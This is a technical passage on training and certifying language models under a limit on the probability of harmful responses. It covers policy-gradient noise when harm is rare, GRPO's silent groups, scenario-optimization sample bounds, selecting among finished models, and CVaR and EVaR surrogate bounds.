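This is the score-function gradient. (Statisticians call ∇log π the score, which is unrelated to the harm score.) The judge only has to supply the value of h, so it can be a person or a non-differentiable program. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which software can differentiate easily. In the fraud example, with p for the probability of helping, the slope of log p is 1 − p. The formula gives p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at θ = 0 and matches the 250 jumps.

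*Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2022) derives the corresponding formula for the probability that a whole trajectory stays safe. Earlier researchers had replaced that probability with a bound or approximated its gradient.

In practice, the software samples a batch of responses, the judge labels them, and training lowers the log-probability of each harmful one. The harmless responses don't affect the update because their h is 0.

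### The price of rarity

The score-function gradient is unbiased, which means that its average over many batches is correct. A single batch can still be almost useless. In the fraud example, each harmful response contributes 1 − p and each refusal contributes 0, so the estimated gradient is just the count of harmful responses times a constant. It is exactly as noisy as the estimated harm rate. With n responses, the standard error of either estimate, relative to its true value, is

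√((1 − p) / (np)).

The following table shows what this means for three harm probabilities, if every response has the same chance of being harmful.

| Harm probability | Batches of 512 with any harmful response | Groups of 16 with any harmful response | Responses needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.4% | 14.9% | about 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 1.6% | about 100,000 |
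| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.16% | about 1 million |

If a model gives a harmful response 1 time in 10,000, about 19 out of 20 batches of 512 responses contain no harmful response and give a gradient of zero. A batch with one harmful response gives an estimated rate of 1 in 512, almost 20 times too high. The problem is worse in real models than in this example, because their harmful responses differ from each other and have gradients that point in different directions.

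The signal also fades as training succeeds. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) showed this in an experiment small enough for an exact calculation. DistilGPT2, a small language model, was trained to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens and without swear words. Two standard reinforcement-learning methods quickly reduced the probability of a bad completion, then made little further progress, because the model now rarely produced a bad completion to penalize. Training could still lower the probability of bad completions indirectly, by raising the probability of other responses or lowering that of similar ones, but this evidently had little effect.

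### Groups in which every response is harmless

Rarity is especially a problem for methods that learn by comparing several responses to the same prompt. The most common of these, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples G responses, scores them, subtracts the group's average score from each and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each response.

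Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the update when every score is 0 or 1. They had maths answers in mind, but the algebra is the same for harm labels. If k of the G responses are harmless, the update equals

√(k(G − k)) / G

times the difference between the average ∇log π of the harmless responses and that of the harmful ones. In a group of 16, the multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.24 if one response is harmful, and 0 if none or all are. Bay and Yearick call a unanimous group silent. Using logged answers to 215,608 maths problems, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. For harm at 1 in 10,000 and groups of 16, the figure is 99.84%.

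A group of responses also gives no training signal when all of them are harmful. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with yes-or-no safety rewards, and half of their groups of eight contained only unsafe responses. They regard a group with only safe responses as a sign that training on that prompt is finished. That is reasonable if the aim is a good average, but not if the limit is strict. A model that responds harmfully once in 1,000 tries must still cut that rate tenfold to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, but 99.2% of its groups of eight contain only safe responses and so give no signal.

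The training signal also depends on how the harm is distributed over prompts. A pooled rate of 1 in 10,000 could come from one prompt in 5,000 that gets a harmful response half of the time. A group of 16 responses drawn for that prompt will almost certainly include both harmful and harmless ones, which gives a strong signal, but training rarely samples that prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation biases the update. It makes the update about four times larger when one response in 16 is harmful, but only twice as large when half are. A developer worried about rare harm may welcome the extra weight on lopsided groups, but the combined update no longer follows the gradient of the pooled harm probability. Subtracting the group's average does not cause this problem, because it only rescales an unbiased estimate by a constant.

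One advantage of rarely sampling harmful outputs is that training is less likely to reinforce them. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares GRPO with a method that learns from the best- and worst-scoring of 160 candidate responses. It argues that GRPO can reinforce only what a model generates consistently, whereas the larger pool can bring a rare harmful strategy into training if that strategy happens to earn a high reward.

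### A penalty weight that follows a count of zero

The penalty weight λ has to learn from the same counts. The standard update, which Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, amounts to

λ ← max(0, λ + s · (Ĥ − α)),

where Ĥ is the share of harmful responses in the latest batch and s is a step size.

If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the model is exactly at it, 95% of batches of 512 contain no harmful responses, and each of these lowers the penalty λ by 0.0001s. A batch with one harmful response raises λ by about 0.00185s, which takes 18 or 19 harmless batches to undo. If the model is at twice the limit, 90% of batches still contain no harmful responses and lower the penalty, so λ rises on average only because the occasional increases are much larger than the decreases.

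A large λ also doesn't help when a batch contains no harmful outputs, because it multiplies labels that are all zero. It increases the size of the rare corrections but doesn't make them more frequent.

λ cannot fall below zero, which biases training towards caution. When λ is zero, a harmless batch cannot lower it, but a chance violation still raises it. A model comfortably within the limit will therefore be penalized somewhat on average, which may make it less useful. Averaging the count over many batches would make λ steadier, but a million responses fill about 1,950 batches, and the model changes after each one, so most of the average would describe older versions of the model.

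Girgis and colleagues found another problem with using λ in GRPO. If developers combine the reward and the penalty into one number before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, changing λ also changes the divisor, and with it the weight on the reward and on every other constraint. Girgis and colleagues instead standardize the reward and each harm label separately before combining them. This kept models closer to their limits in a grid game, a driving benchmark and a maths task. The limits in the grid game were 1%, or about five violations in a batch of 512. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate scaling doesn't exactly preserve the original penalized objective. λ can still rise until the measured rate meets the limit, but the zero-gap results for constrained reinforcement learning no longer guarantee that the policy is the most useful one available.

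### Baselines and graded scores

The cheapest way to reduce noise is a baseline, a number b subtracted from every label:

∇H = E[(h(x,y) − b) · ∇log π(y|x)].

Subtracting the baseline b adds no bias, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 and so the average of ∇log π is zero. A common choice for b is the average label of the other responses to the same prompt. In the fraud example, setting b = p removes all of the variance when p is one half, but only about 0.02% when p is 1 in 10,000. A baseline helps when harmful and harmless responses are both common, but it can't make up for a batch with no harmful responses.

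Graded scores provide a training signal from every response. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* used the graded cost model from Safe RLHF and, starting from an already trained model, needed only 20 steps with a batch size of 16, or 320 examples, to adjust λ and the policy. At a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, 320 yes-or-no labels would all be zero 97% of the time. But constraining a graded score limits its average, which may be a poor guide to the probability of harm.

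A graded cost can also destabilize training. *LACONIC* (2026) limited response length L to a budget of B tokens using the linear cost (L − B)/B, and early in training the model collapsed into extremely short, degenerate outputs. The linear cost keeps falling as a response gets shorter, even far below the budget. A clipped cost avoided the collapse, and the final model answered slightly more questions correctly with about a third fewer tokens. A harm score that keeps rewarding extra harmlessness could encourage needless refusals in the same way.

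A scorer like Han's, which returns the probability of harm, avoids the mismatch, but it must be more accurate as harm gets rarer. If it gives every harmless response a probability of 0.1%, a model that produces harmful responses 0.01% of the time appears to do so 0.11% of the time, eleven times the true rate. Even a perfect scorer would not help much if the batch missed the few blatantly harmful responses that accounted for nearly all of the risk.

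### Looking for harm on purpose

Mixed groups give the strongest training signal, so developers can choose prompts that produce them. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that GRPO's gradient is largest when outcomes split evenly, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the method as a natural curriculum that concentrates on prompts at the edge of a model's ability. In safety training, those are prompts that produce a harmful response about half the time. The harm rate on these prompts doesn't directly measure the rate in ordinary traffic, so setting λ requires either a separate count from ordinary prompts or a correction for how often each hard prompt occurs in that traffic. Whether the training also reduces harm on ordinary prompts depends on how well it generalizes.

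Developers can also keep the prompts and discard the silent groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces them with new groups until it has enough mixed ones. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with prompt difficulties like those of maths problems and groups of eight, this took 3.5 times as many samples. At a harm probability of 1 in 10,000, it would take about 625 groups of 16, or 10,000 responses, to find one mixed group. The mixed groups also can't be used to update λ, because each has at least one harmful response in 16, so they overstate the harm rate. *EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys other fixes, such as skipping prompts that will probably be silent or deriving a signal from the model's uncertainty about each token. It describes finding a principled signal for silent groups as an open challenge.

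General-purpose repairs to GRPO have not done well in safety training so far. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tried three on Qwen3-8B and measured an average error that combined harmful responses with needless refusals. Plain GRPO had an error of 15.5%, and the repaired versions had errors between 16.1% and 16.5%. Their own system, which also trains on safe reference answers to harmful prompts, reached 1.9%. The reference answers explain only part of the gain, since a version without them still reached 4.7%. Training on them adds an imitation term to GRPO's objective, which gives a signal even when every response in a group gets the same reward, but this term is not part of the gradient of the harm probability. It should help most where a model almost never answers safely, and much less where 9,999 responses in 10,000 are already safe.

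Importance sampling goes after the rare responses directly. The software draws responses from a second distribution q that produces harm more often, and weights each one to correct for this:

∇H = E[(π(y|x) / q(y|x)) · h(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x)], with y drawn from q.

In the fraud example, if q helps half of the time and the model helps once in 10,000 tries, it takes 100 responses from q to get a 10% relative error, compared with a million from the model. The estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every harmful response that the model can. But if half of the model's harmful responses are malware and q almost never writes malware, most estimates will be about half the true value, and a few will be far too high.

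Zhao and colleagues built a training method, RePULSe, on this idea. They train a second language model to write low-reward responses, then lower the main model's probability of writing them. The sample weights are self-normalized (rescaled to sum to 1), which introduces some bias. If the second model targeted only responses below a reward threshold and matched its target exactly, the penalty would follow the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the harm probability for a prompt. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would then count as much as going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, so the penalty would not weaken as harm became rarer. But in a few trials, the threshold version did worse. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it often gave no signal because no sampled response fell below the threshold. They switched to a smooth weighting that favors low rewards, so the penalty no longer targets the harm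 probability itself.

In the DistilGPT2 experiment, RePULSe kept reducing the probability of a bad completion after the standard methods had stalled, with nearly the same average reward. It also improved the trade-off between average performance and rare bad outputs for models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, so for the same total number of samples it made half as many updates to the main model. Those updates were enough when the main model was close to the end of its training, but otherwise standard training with twice the updates did much better. Zhao and colleagues also expect the second model to be harder to train when the main model rarely produces harmful responses from the start, because there are then few examples to learn from. The second model is trained to produce harmful text, so a capable one would be dangerous if it leaked.

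Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, which finds inputs that cause the bad behavior and trains on them. Both fail if the search finds nothing. They propose estimating the probability from the model's internal activations instead, by fitting a distribution to ordinary samples and extrapolating into its tail. If the estimate were differentiable, training could lower it without finding a harmful example. In their tests on single-token outputs from small models, this approach was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling.

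## Can a sample of test cases stand in for the probability?

Developers cannot compute a language model's violation probability exactly, because the sum runs over every prompt and every possible response. Planners often handle this kind of problem by sampling a finite set of cases, called scenarios, and applying the constraint to those instead, which is easy to check. But an optimizer searches for the best solution that passes the sampled cases, and that solution may do worse on other cases.

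### Every sampled case must pass

Calafiore and Campi introduced the scenario approach in the mid-2000s. The planner draws N cases independently, finds the best solution that satisfies the constraint in all of them, and bounds that solution's violation probability using N and the number of decision variables.

Suppose a developer adds a filter to the outputs of a finished model and must choose its strictness, a number between 0 and 1. Each harmful response has a minimum strictness at which the filter blocks it. For a harmless response, this minimum is 0. A stricter filter also blocks more harmless responses, so the developer wants the lowest setting that works. Under the scenario approach, the developer draws N prompts with one response each and sets the strictness to the highest minimum among those responses.

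If the limit α is 1%, this setting is too low only if none of the N cases came from the most demanding 1% of responses, which happens with probability at most 0.99^N. With 688 cases, that is just under 0.1%. The guarantee involves two probabilities. The limit α applies to future responses, while the confidence failure η, here 0.1%, is the chance that the sampled cases led to a setting that breaks the limit.

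For d decision variables, Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that the chance of ending up with a violation probability above α is at most

Σ C(N,i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. With one variable, this is the (1 − α)^N of the filter example. With two variables, the same limit and the same confidence take 920 cases instead of 688.

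The number of variables matters because it limits how many cases can influence the solution. A support scenario is a case whose removal would change the solution. The filter has only one, the response that needed the highest strictness. Geng and Xie explain that a convex problem with d variables has at most d support scenarios. Removing any one of the other cases would not change the solution, so they act much like fresh tests that it has passed.

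A simpler formula, which Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli (2019), in *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks*, give along with the exact bound, is that the guarantee holds if

N ≥ (2/α) · (d − 1 + ln(1/η)).

The required number of cases depends on the confidence failure only through a logarithm, so demanding more confidence adds few cases. But it grows linearly with the number of variables. Some fine-tuning methods train only a small set of added parameters, but even ten million of them, with α at 1%, would require about two billion cases. Grammatico and colleagues cite a version of the formula with 1.58 in place of the 2, which still requires 1.6 billion. By comparison, Angell and colleagues drew about three million responses from each model they tested.

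Even two billion cases would not give a valid guarantee, because the theorem assumes a convex problem. For each sampled case, the parameter settings that satisfy the constraint would have to form a convex set, and a neural network breaks this condition, as the toy network with two parameters showed. The assumption matters even when only the objective violates it. Grammatico and colleagues construct a problem with convex constraints and a nonconvex objective in which the number of support scenarios can grow without limit.

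An older theory does without convexity. It replaces d with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension ξ, which measures how many different patterns of passes and failures the available solutions can produce, and requires

N ≥ (4/α) · (ξ ln(12/α) + ln(2/η)).

This guarantee covers every solution that passes all N cases, which is useful for neural networks because nobody can be sure of finding the best solution. But the VC dimension is hard to compute and can be infinite. If it were ten million for the fine-tuned model, the formula would require about 28 billion cases.

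### Letting some cases fail

A solution that has to pass every sampled case is often far more restrictive than the limit requires. *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Campi and Garatti, 2010) shows this with a problem like the filter example, whose requirements are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and whose tolerance is 20%. With 15 cases that must all pass, the chance of exceeding the tolerance is 3.5%, but the violation probability averages only about 6%. If the planner instead draws 552 cases and ignores the 93 most demanding, the chance of exceeding the tolerance is about the same, and the violation probability averages 17%. The second method gives a much less restrictive solution at about the same risk of breaking the limit, but needs more data.

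Their general method is called sampling-and-discarding. The planner removes k of the N cases by any rule, so long as the final solution violates all the removed ones. The guarantee then holds if

C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ C(N,i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)^(N−i) ≤ η, summed from i = 0 to k + d − 1.

The factor in front of the sum is the price for choosing which cases to drop after seeing them.

In a larger example, Campi and Garatti fitted a cubic curve to 2,000 data points and looked for the narrowest strip around it that contained them. The strip holding all of them was 6.08 wide, and its violation probability was guaranteed to be at most 1.7%. Dropping 90 points, chosen by a simple greedy rule, cut the width to 2.06 and raised the bound to 9.7%. The dropped points were 4.5% of the sample, so the bound is about twice the sample's failure rate. With more data the two converge. The theorem again assumes convex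 constraints, and its bound still depends on the number of variables, so it doesn't help with ten million parameters.

Sample-average approximation also lets cases fail, but it doesn't need convexity. It replaces the violation probability with the share of sampled cases that fail and requires that share to stay below a level α′. If the planner sets α′ equal to α, the optimizer tends to choose solutions that fail less often on the sample than they would in general, so their true violation probability may well exceed α. Luedtke and Ahmed therefore set α′ below α. In *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints* (2007), they show that with enough sampled cases, solutions to this stricter problem meet the original limit with high probability, and they estimate in advance how many cases are needed.

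For continuous decisions, their theorem, as Geng and Xie present it, requires the constraint function to be Lipschitz, meaning that a change in the decision changes the function's value by at most a fixed multiple of that change. A language model's harm score can jump when a parameter barely changes, so it doesn't meet this condition. The required sample size also grows with the number of variables and with 1/(α − α′)². For ten million parameters, a 1% limit and α′ at 0.5%, it would be well over 100 billion.

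If the planner chooses from a finite list of solutions, the theory holds without convexity or the Lipschitz condition, and the required sample size grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

### How a model can pass the sample and fail elsewhere

These sample sizes are pessimistic because the theorems allow for the worst solution that could pass. For example, a model could store 10,000 sampled prompts, refuse each of them, and help with every other harmful request. It would have no violations on the sample, but its violation probability on new harmful requests would be close to 100%. A neural network with millions of parameters can memorize a good deal in this way. It usually learns something more general, but we can't tell how much from its score on the training cases.

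Selection has the same effect without any memorization. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 versions of a model, each with a true violation probability of 5%, on the same 100 cases. Each version has a 0.95^100, or 0.6%, chance of passing all 100. If the versions fail on unrelated cases, about six of the 1,000 will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 99.7%. A developer who keeps a version that passed will have a model with a perfect test result but a violation probability five times a 1% limit. Training searches far more than 1,000 versions and uses the test results to guide the search.

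### Counting the cases that decided the answer

Ten million parameters allow a great many solutions, but the result of a particular training run may depend on only a few of its cases. Campi, Garatti and Federico Ramponi built a theory for nonconvex problems on this idea in 2018. After training, the developer looks for a small set of k cases that would have produced exactly the same model on their own, and a smaller k gives a stronger guarantee.

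A short calculation shows why this works without convexity. Fix a set of k cases and consider the model that training on them alone would produce. The other N − k cases had no influence on that model. If its violation probability is above some level v, it passes all of them with probability at most (1 − v)^(N−k). There are C(N,k) sets of this size, so the chance that any of them yields such a model is at most C(N,k) · (1 − v)^(N−k). The developer doesn't know k beforehand, so the calculation divides the confidence failure η equally among the N possible values from 0 to N − 1. The guaranteed bound on the violation probability is then

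v(k) = 1 − [η / (N · C(N,k))]^(1/(N−k)).

For 10,000 cases, all passed by the final model, and η at 0.1%, the formula gives these bounds.

| Cases that decided the model | Guaranteed bound on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93% |
| 100 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 30% |
| 5,000 | 75% |

The developer can guarantee a 1% limit only if no more than 11 of the 10,000 cases determined the model. If 100 cases determined it, the developer would need about 78,000 cases to guarantee the same limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so the theory could in principle give useful bounds for very large networks.

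Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't benefit from this, because removing nearly any training case would give slightly different parameters. So k is close to N, and the bound is close to 100%. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) reports that the nonconvex theory includes an extreme example in which every case is a support scenario.

Finding a small deciding set also takes a lot of computation. In a convex problem, the constraints that decide the solution are easy to spot because they are the ones it only just satisfies. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) notes that this shortcut fails in nonconvex problems. It instead collects the cases that mattered at each iteration of the solver, which overestimates how many cases decide the solution. A greedy search can find a set from which no case can be dropped, but *Two-stage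 Robust Energy Storage Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2021) points out that this requires solving one nonconvex problem for every case. For a language model, that would mean 10,000 training runs. The developer also can't fix the sample size in advance, because the quality of the guarantee is known only after the solution is computed, as *Scenario Approach for Minmax Optimization with Emphasis on the Nonconvex Case* (Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar, 2019) explains.

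Another way is to change the training so that only a few cases determine the result. Paccagnan and colleagues proposed such a method, Pick-to-Learn, in 2024. As *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) describes it, the method tests an initial model on the whole dataset, adds the case with the largest loss to a small training set, trains the model on that set, and tests again. It stops when the model makes no errors on the cases outside the set. The cases it picked are the only ones that influenced the model. *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) says that no earlier method of this kind existed for deep neural networks, and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) calls Pick-to-Learn very effective at producing tight bounds for these networks.

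So the nonconvex theory can give useful bounds for neural networks, but only for networks trained to suit it. Pick-to-Learn might work well on a language model that already refuses almost all harmful requests, since training on a few well-chosen cases could fix the remaining failures. The initial model must not have trained on any of the N cases, though, and every round requires a training run and a new test on the full dataset. If the model still fails on a few unpicked cases, and more training can't fix those failures without causing new ones, the procedure keeps adding cases and the bound gets weaker.

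Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, avoid counting how many cases determined a solution. They say that this count typically takes time exponential in N to compute and that the resulting bound is still conservative. For problems that a planner solves repeatedly with small changes, they record the risk of earlier solutions and use it to learn how many cases the next one needs. Their method has to measure the risk of every solution separately, usually with extra samples. A developer who can collect those samples could use them to check the final model directly.

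### The model changes its own cases

All of these guarantees assume that the cases come from a fixed distribution. The filter met this assumption because the model behind it had finished training. During training, the prompts still come from a fixed distribution, but the responses do not, because training keeps changing the policy that generates them.

Suppose a developer logs 10,000 prompts with the current model's responses and requires that at most 1% of the logged responses be harmful. Changing the model's parameters doesn't change the logged responses or their labels. So if 3% are harmful, no new model can satisfy the requirement, and if 0.5% are, every model satisfies it, including one that helps with every fraud request. Importance sampling would make the requirement depend on the parameters again, but its weights become erratic once the new model differs much from the current one.

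If each case instead pairs a prompt with the random numbers used in the Gumbel-max construction, the distribution of cases no longer depends on the parameters. The developer must then regenerate all N responses after every change to the model. Theorems that require convexity or the Lipschitz condition still don't apply, because the harm score jumps, but the counting argument applies because it requires neither.

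The prompts can shift too, since people who want harmful output adapt to the defenses they meet. In *Performative Scenario Optimization*, Zhu and Han (2026) study problems in which the decision changes the distribution of cases. Their method draws cases under the current decision, computes the best decision for those cases, deploys it, and repeats with a slowly growing sample. They look for a decision that is optimal for the cases it brings about. They prove that the process converges to such a decision if the objective and constraints are convex and decisions affect the distribution only weakly. This decision meets the limit for the cases it brings about, but a different one might have led to easier cases and a better result.

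Zhu and Han illustrate this with a linear filter that screens prompts while attackers reword them to get through. The example is less convincing than the theorem, because the formula for the attackers' response has the wrong sign for evasion. It moves malicious prompts further into the region the filter blocks, which makes the constraint easier to meet. Training a language model would also be hard to reconcile with the weak-effect condition, since training is meant to change the distribution of responses.

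Sampling only prompts, and treating each one as a case, avoids the problem of changing responses but creates another. The constraint for a prompt x would be that its harm probability p(x) stays below α, but the developer can't determine p(x) from the prompt alone. One response is weak evidence, because a prompt with a 10% chance of harm gets a harmless response nine times out of ten. With η at 0.1%, the developer needs 688 responses without a violation to establish that p(x) is at most 1% for a single prompt. Establishing this for 1,000 prompts at once requires 1,375 responses each, or almost 1.4 million in total. The developer would have to repeat this sampling whenever training changed the model.

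### Choosing among finished models

Most of these difficulties disappear if the developer separates training from selection. Training can use any method and any data, and it needs no guarantee. It produces a short list of finished models, perhaps the same model trained with 20 different penalty weights. The developer then draws fresh prompts that played no part in training and has every candidate respond to each prompt once. The developer keeps only the candidates with no harmful response and deploys the most useful of these. Its parameters no longer change, so its distribution of responses is fixed, and a pooled limit needs only one response per prompt.

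The required number of prompts follows from the same reasoning as in the filter example. A candidate whose violation probability exceeds α passes N fresh cases with probability below (1 − α)^N. With M candidates, the chance that at least one such model passes is at most the sum of the separate chances, M · (1 − α)^N. Setting this to at most η and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(M/η) / −ln(1 − α).

For 20 candidates, with α at 1% and η at 0.1%, 9.90 / 0.01005 rounds up to 986, so 986 cases are enough. The slightly simpler bound ln(M/η)/α gives 991. All the candidates can share the same prompts, because adding up the chances is valid even when the models tend to fail together.

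The number of prompts needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the shape of the allowed set, and it grows only slowly with the number of candidates. A single candidate would need 688 prompts, and a million candidates would need 2,062. Tightening the limit has a much larger effect. At α = 1 in 10,000, the 20 candidates would need about 99,000 prompts, or almost two million responses in total.

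The guarantee requires the developer to complete the list of candidates before seeing any results. If all 20 candidates fail and the developer retrains them to fix the failures, the old prompts have influenced the new models, so a second round needs a new sample. The chances of error add up, so if η is 0.1% in each round, the guarantee has up to a 0.2% chance of failing across the two. Grammatico and colleagues prove a similar result for candidates that come from different optimization procedures, each with its own chance of breaking the limit.

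The cases also have to be independent. Suppose a model always responds harmfully to 5% of prompts and never to the rest. A test with 986 different prompts will almost certainly reveal this. If the developer instead draws ten prompts and collects about 99 responses to each, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten triggers harmful responses and the model passes.

Requiring zero violations also rejects many good models. A candidate with a true harm rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the limit, has only a 37% chance of producing no violations in 986 cases. The developer can allow a few violations by using a larger sample. With about 2,900 cases, the same 20 candidates and the same confidence, a model can have up to ten violations and still qualify. The candidate with the 0.1% rate would then pass almost every time.

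If several candidates pass, the developer can also send each request to one of them at random. This requires no further testing, because the guarantee covers all the passing models at once and mixing them keeps the service within the pooled limit.

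## What do conservative upper bounds on the probability cost?

Developers can test finished models to find which ones meet a limit, but these tests don't help them train a model that will pass. Planners often handle this by replacing the violation probability with a surrogate bound, a smoother quantity that is never smaller than the probability. Keeping the surrogate below α therefore keeps the probability below α too. But this also excludes some policies that meet the limit, because their surrogate is above α, and the most useful policy may be one of them.

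### A function that never falls below the label

Let z = c(x,y) − τ be the amount by which a response's harm score exceeds the threshold. The violation probability is the average of a label that is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, replace the label with a convex function ψ(z) that is never negative, never decreases, equals 1 at z = 0 and exceeds 1 when z is positive. This function is never below the label, so its average is never below the label's average:

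P[z > 0] ≤ E[ψ(z)].

Multiplying every z by a positive number β doesn't change which ones are positive, so the inequality also holds for ψ(βz). The developer can use whichever β gives the lowest bound.

One choice for ψ(βz) is the ramp, max(1 + βz, 0). It is zero up to z = −1/β and then rises linearly, reaching 1 at z = 0. Another choice is the exponential, exp(βz), which is positive everywhere and grows much faster for high scores.

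No convex choice gives a lower bound than the best ramp, and the proof is short. A convex function never falls below its tangents. If ψ has slope a at zero, it is therefore at least 1 + az everywhere, and since it is never negative, it is at least max(1 + az, 0). That is the ramp with β = a. (If the slope is zero, ψ is at least 1 everywhere and the bound is useless.)

### From the ramp to CVaR

The ramp leads to conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Write u for −1/β, the point where the ramp starts to rise. Dividing the requirement E[max(1 + βz, 0)] ≤ α by αβ and rearranging gives

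u + E[max(z − u, 0)] / α ≤ 0.

The left side is lowest when u is the value-at-risk (VaR), the level where the worst fraction α begins. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst fraction α exceeds u. Adding u gives the average of the worst fraction, which is the CVaR. So some ramp bound is at most α exactly when the CVaR is at most zero.

For the exponential, taking logarithms of E[exp(βz)] ≤ α and dividing by β gives

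(1/β) · ln E[exp(βz)] + (1/β) · ln(1/α) ≤ 0.

The first term is the entropic risk, a kind of average that gives high scores more weight as β grows. The lowest value of the whole left side over all β is the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR). Nemirovski and Shapiro require the EVaR to be at most zero and call this constraint the Bernstein approximation, after S. N. Bernstein, whose inequalities for sums of random quantities use the same idea.

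The three measures always satisfy VaR ≤ CVaR ≤ EVaR. Each one is how far the harm threshold would have to move for a policy to pass. The VaR is the smallest shift t for which P[z > t] is at most α. The CVaR is the smallest shift for which some ramp bound on that probability is at most α, and the EVaR is the smallest shift for which some exponential bound is at most α. Since e^v is at least max(1 + v, 0) for every v, any shift that satisfies an exponential bound also satisfies the ramp bound with the same β. Any shift that satisfies a ramp bound also satisfies the chance constraint, because the ramp is never below the label.

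Planners still use the exponential because it can be much easier to compute. If z is a sum of independent quantities, the average of exp(βz) is the product of their separate averages, and the ramp has no such shortcut. The size of the problem also doesn't grow as α shrinks. By comparison, Nemirovski and Shapiro calculate that a version of the scenario approach would need 285,063 sampled cases for 200 variables, a 1% limit and a 1% chance that the solution violates that limit. But a judge's harm score for a response isn't a sum of independent parts, so using the exponential would give a language-model developer a looser bound without making the calculation easier.

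CVaR is the "tightest convex choice" only among functions that treat every case alike. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2022) studies problems where the planner knows only that the distribution lies within a certain distance of a sample. Its approximations give each sampled case a weight between 0 and 1. If all the weights must be equal, CVaR is the best approximation in this family. The best individual weights would make the approximation exact, but finding them is NP-hard because it amounts to deciding which cases may violate the constraint. The paper also shows that the CVaR solution can be arbitrarily worse than the best solution the chance constraint allows.

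### The price for policy A

Recall policy A, which scores +10 on 1% of its responses and −1 on the rest. With the threshold at zero, its ramp bound is

0.01 × (1 + 10β) + 0.99 × max(1 − β, 0).

For β up to 1, this simplifies to 1 − 0.89β, which falls as β rises. Beyond 1, the harmless responses contribute nothing, and the bound rises because of the harmful ones. The lowest value is 11%, at β = 1. The exponential bound,

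0.01 × e^(10β) + 0.99 × e^(−β),

is lowest at β ≈ 0.21, where it is about 88%. Policy A comfortably meets a 5% limit on the violation probability and fails it under both bounds. At α = 5%, its VaR is −1, its CVaR is 1.2 and its EVaR is about 7.4.

The table below adds policy B, which scores +0.5 on 30% of its responses and −1 on the rest. It also includes the square of the ramp, a bound related to Chebyshev's inequality that Geng and Xie list among the standard choices.

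| Quantity, at its best β | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| True violation probability | 1% | 30% |
| Ramp | 11% | 45% |
| Squared ramp | 60% | 61% |
| Exponential | 88% | 75% |

The ramp at least ranks the policies correctly. The squared ramp gives them nearly the same value, and the exponential makes A look worse than B, even though B gives harmful responses 30 times as often.

Rare, severe scores cause this. Suppose a policy gives harmful responses with probability p, that these all score +a, and that its other responses all score −b. If its average score is negative, the best ramp bound is

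p × (1 + a/b).

The multiplier is 11 for policy A and 1.5 for policy B. To pass a 5% limit under the ramp, a policy with A's scores would have to reduce its harm probability from 1% to about 0.45%.

Under the exponential bound, the same policy would need a harm probability of about 2 in 10 quadrillion. The harmless responses contribute roughly e^(−β), so reducing their contribution to 5% requires a β of about 3. But at β = 3, a response that scores +10 counts as e^30, or about ten trillion, violations.

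This strictness reduces usefulness. Under a 1% chance constraint, an even split between the cautious and the bold model had a usefulness of 70, compared with 60 for the cautious model alone. Suppose the 2% of the bold model's responses that are harmful score +10 and the rest score −1. The ramp then counts each harmful response 11 times, so the service can send only about 4.5% of requests to the bold model. The service's usefulness drops to 60.9, which removes almost all of the gain from using the bold model.

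### When a stricter limit is welcome

CVaR takes account of severity, which a chance constraint ignores, so a developer who cares about severity may be glad that policy A fails. If its harmful responses scored +1 instead of +10, its ramp bound would be 2% and it would pass. If they scored +1,000, the bound would be 100%.

CVaR also says something about changes in the traffic. It equals the highest average score that could result if the probabilities of the outcomes shifted, with none growing by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 5%, that factor is 20, so policy A's harmful share could rise from 1% to 20%, which gives

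0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × (−1) = 1.2.

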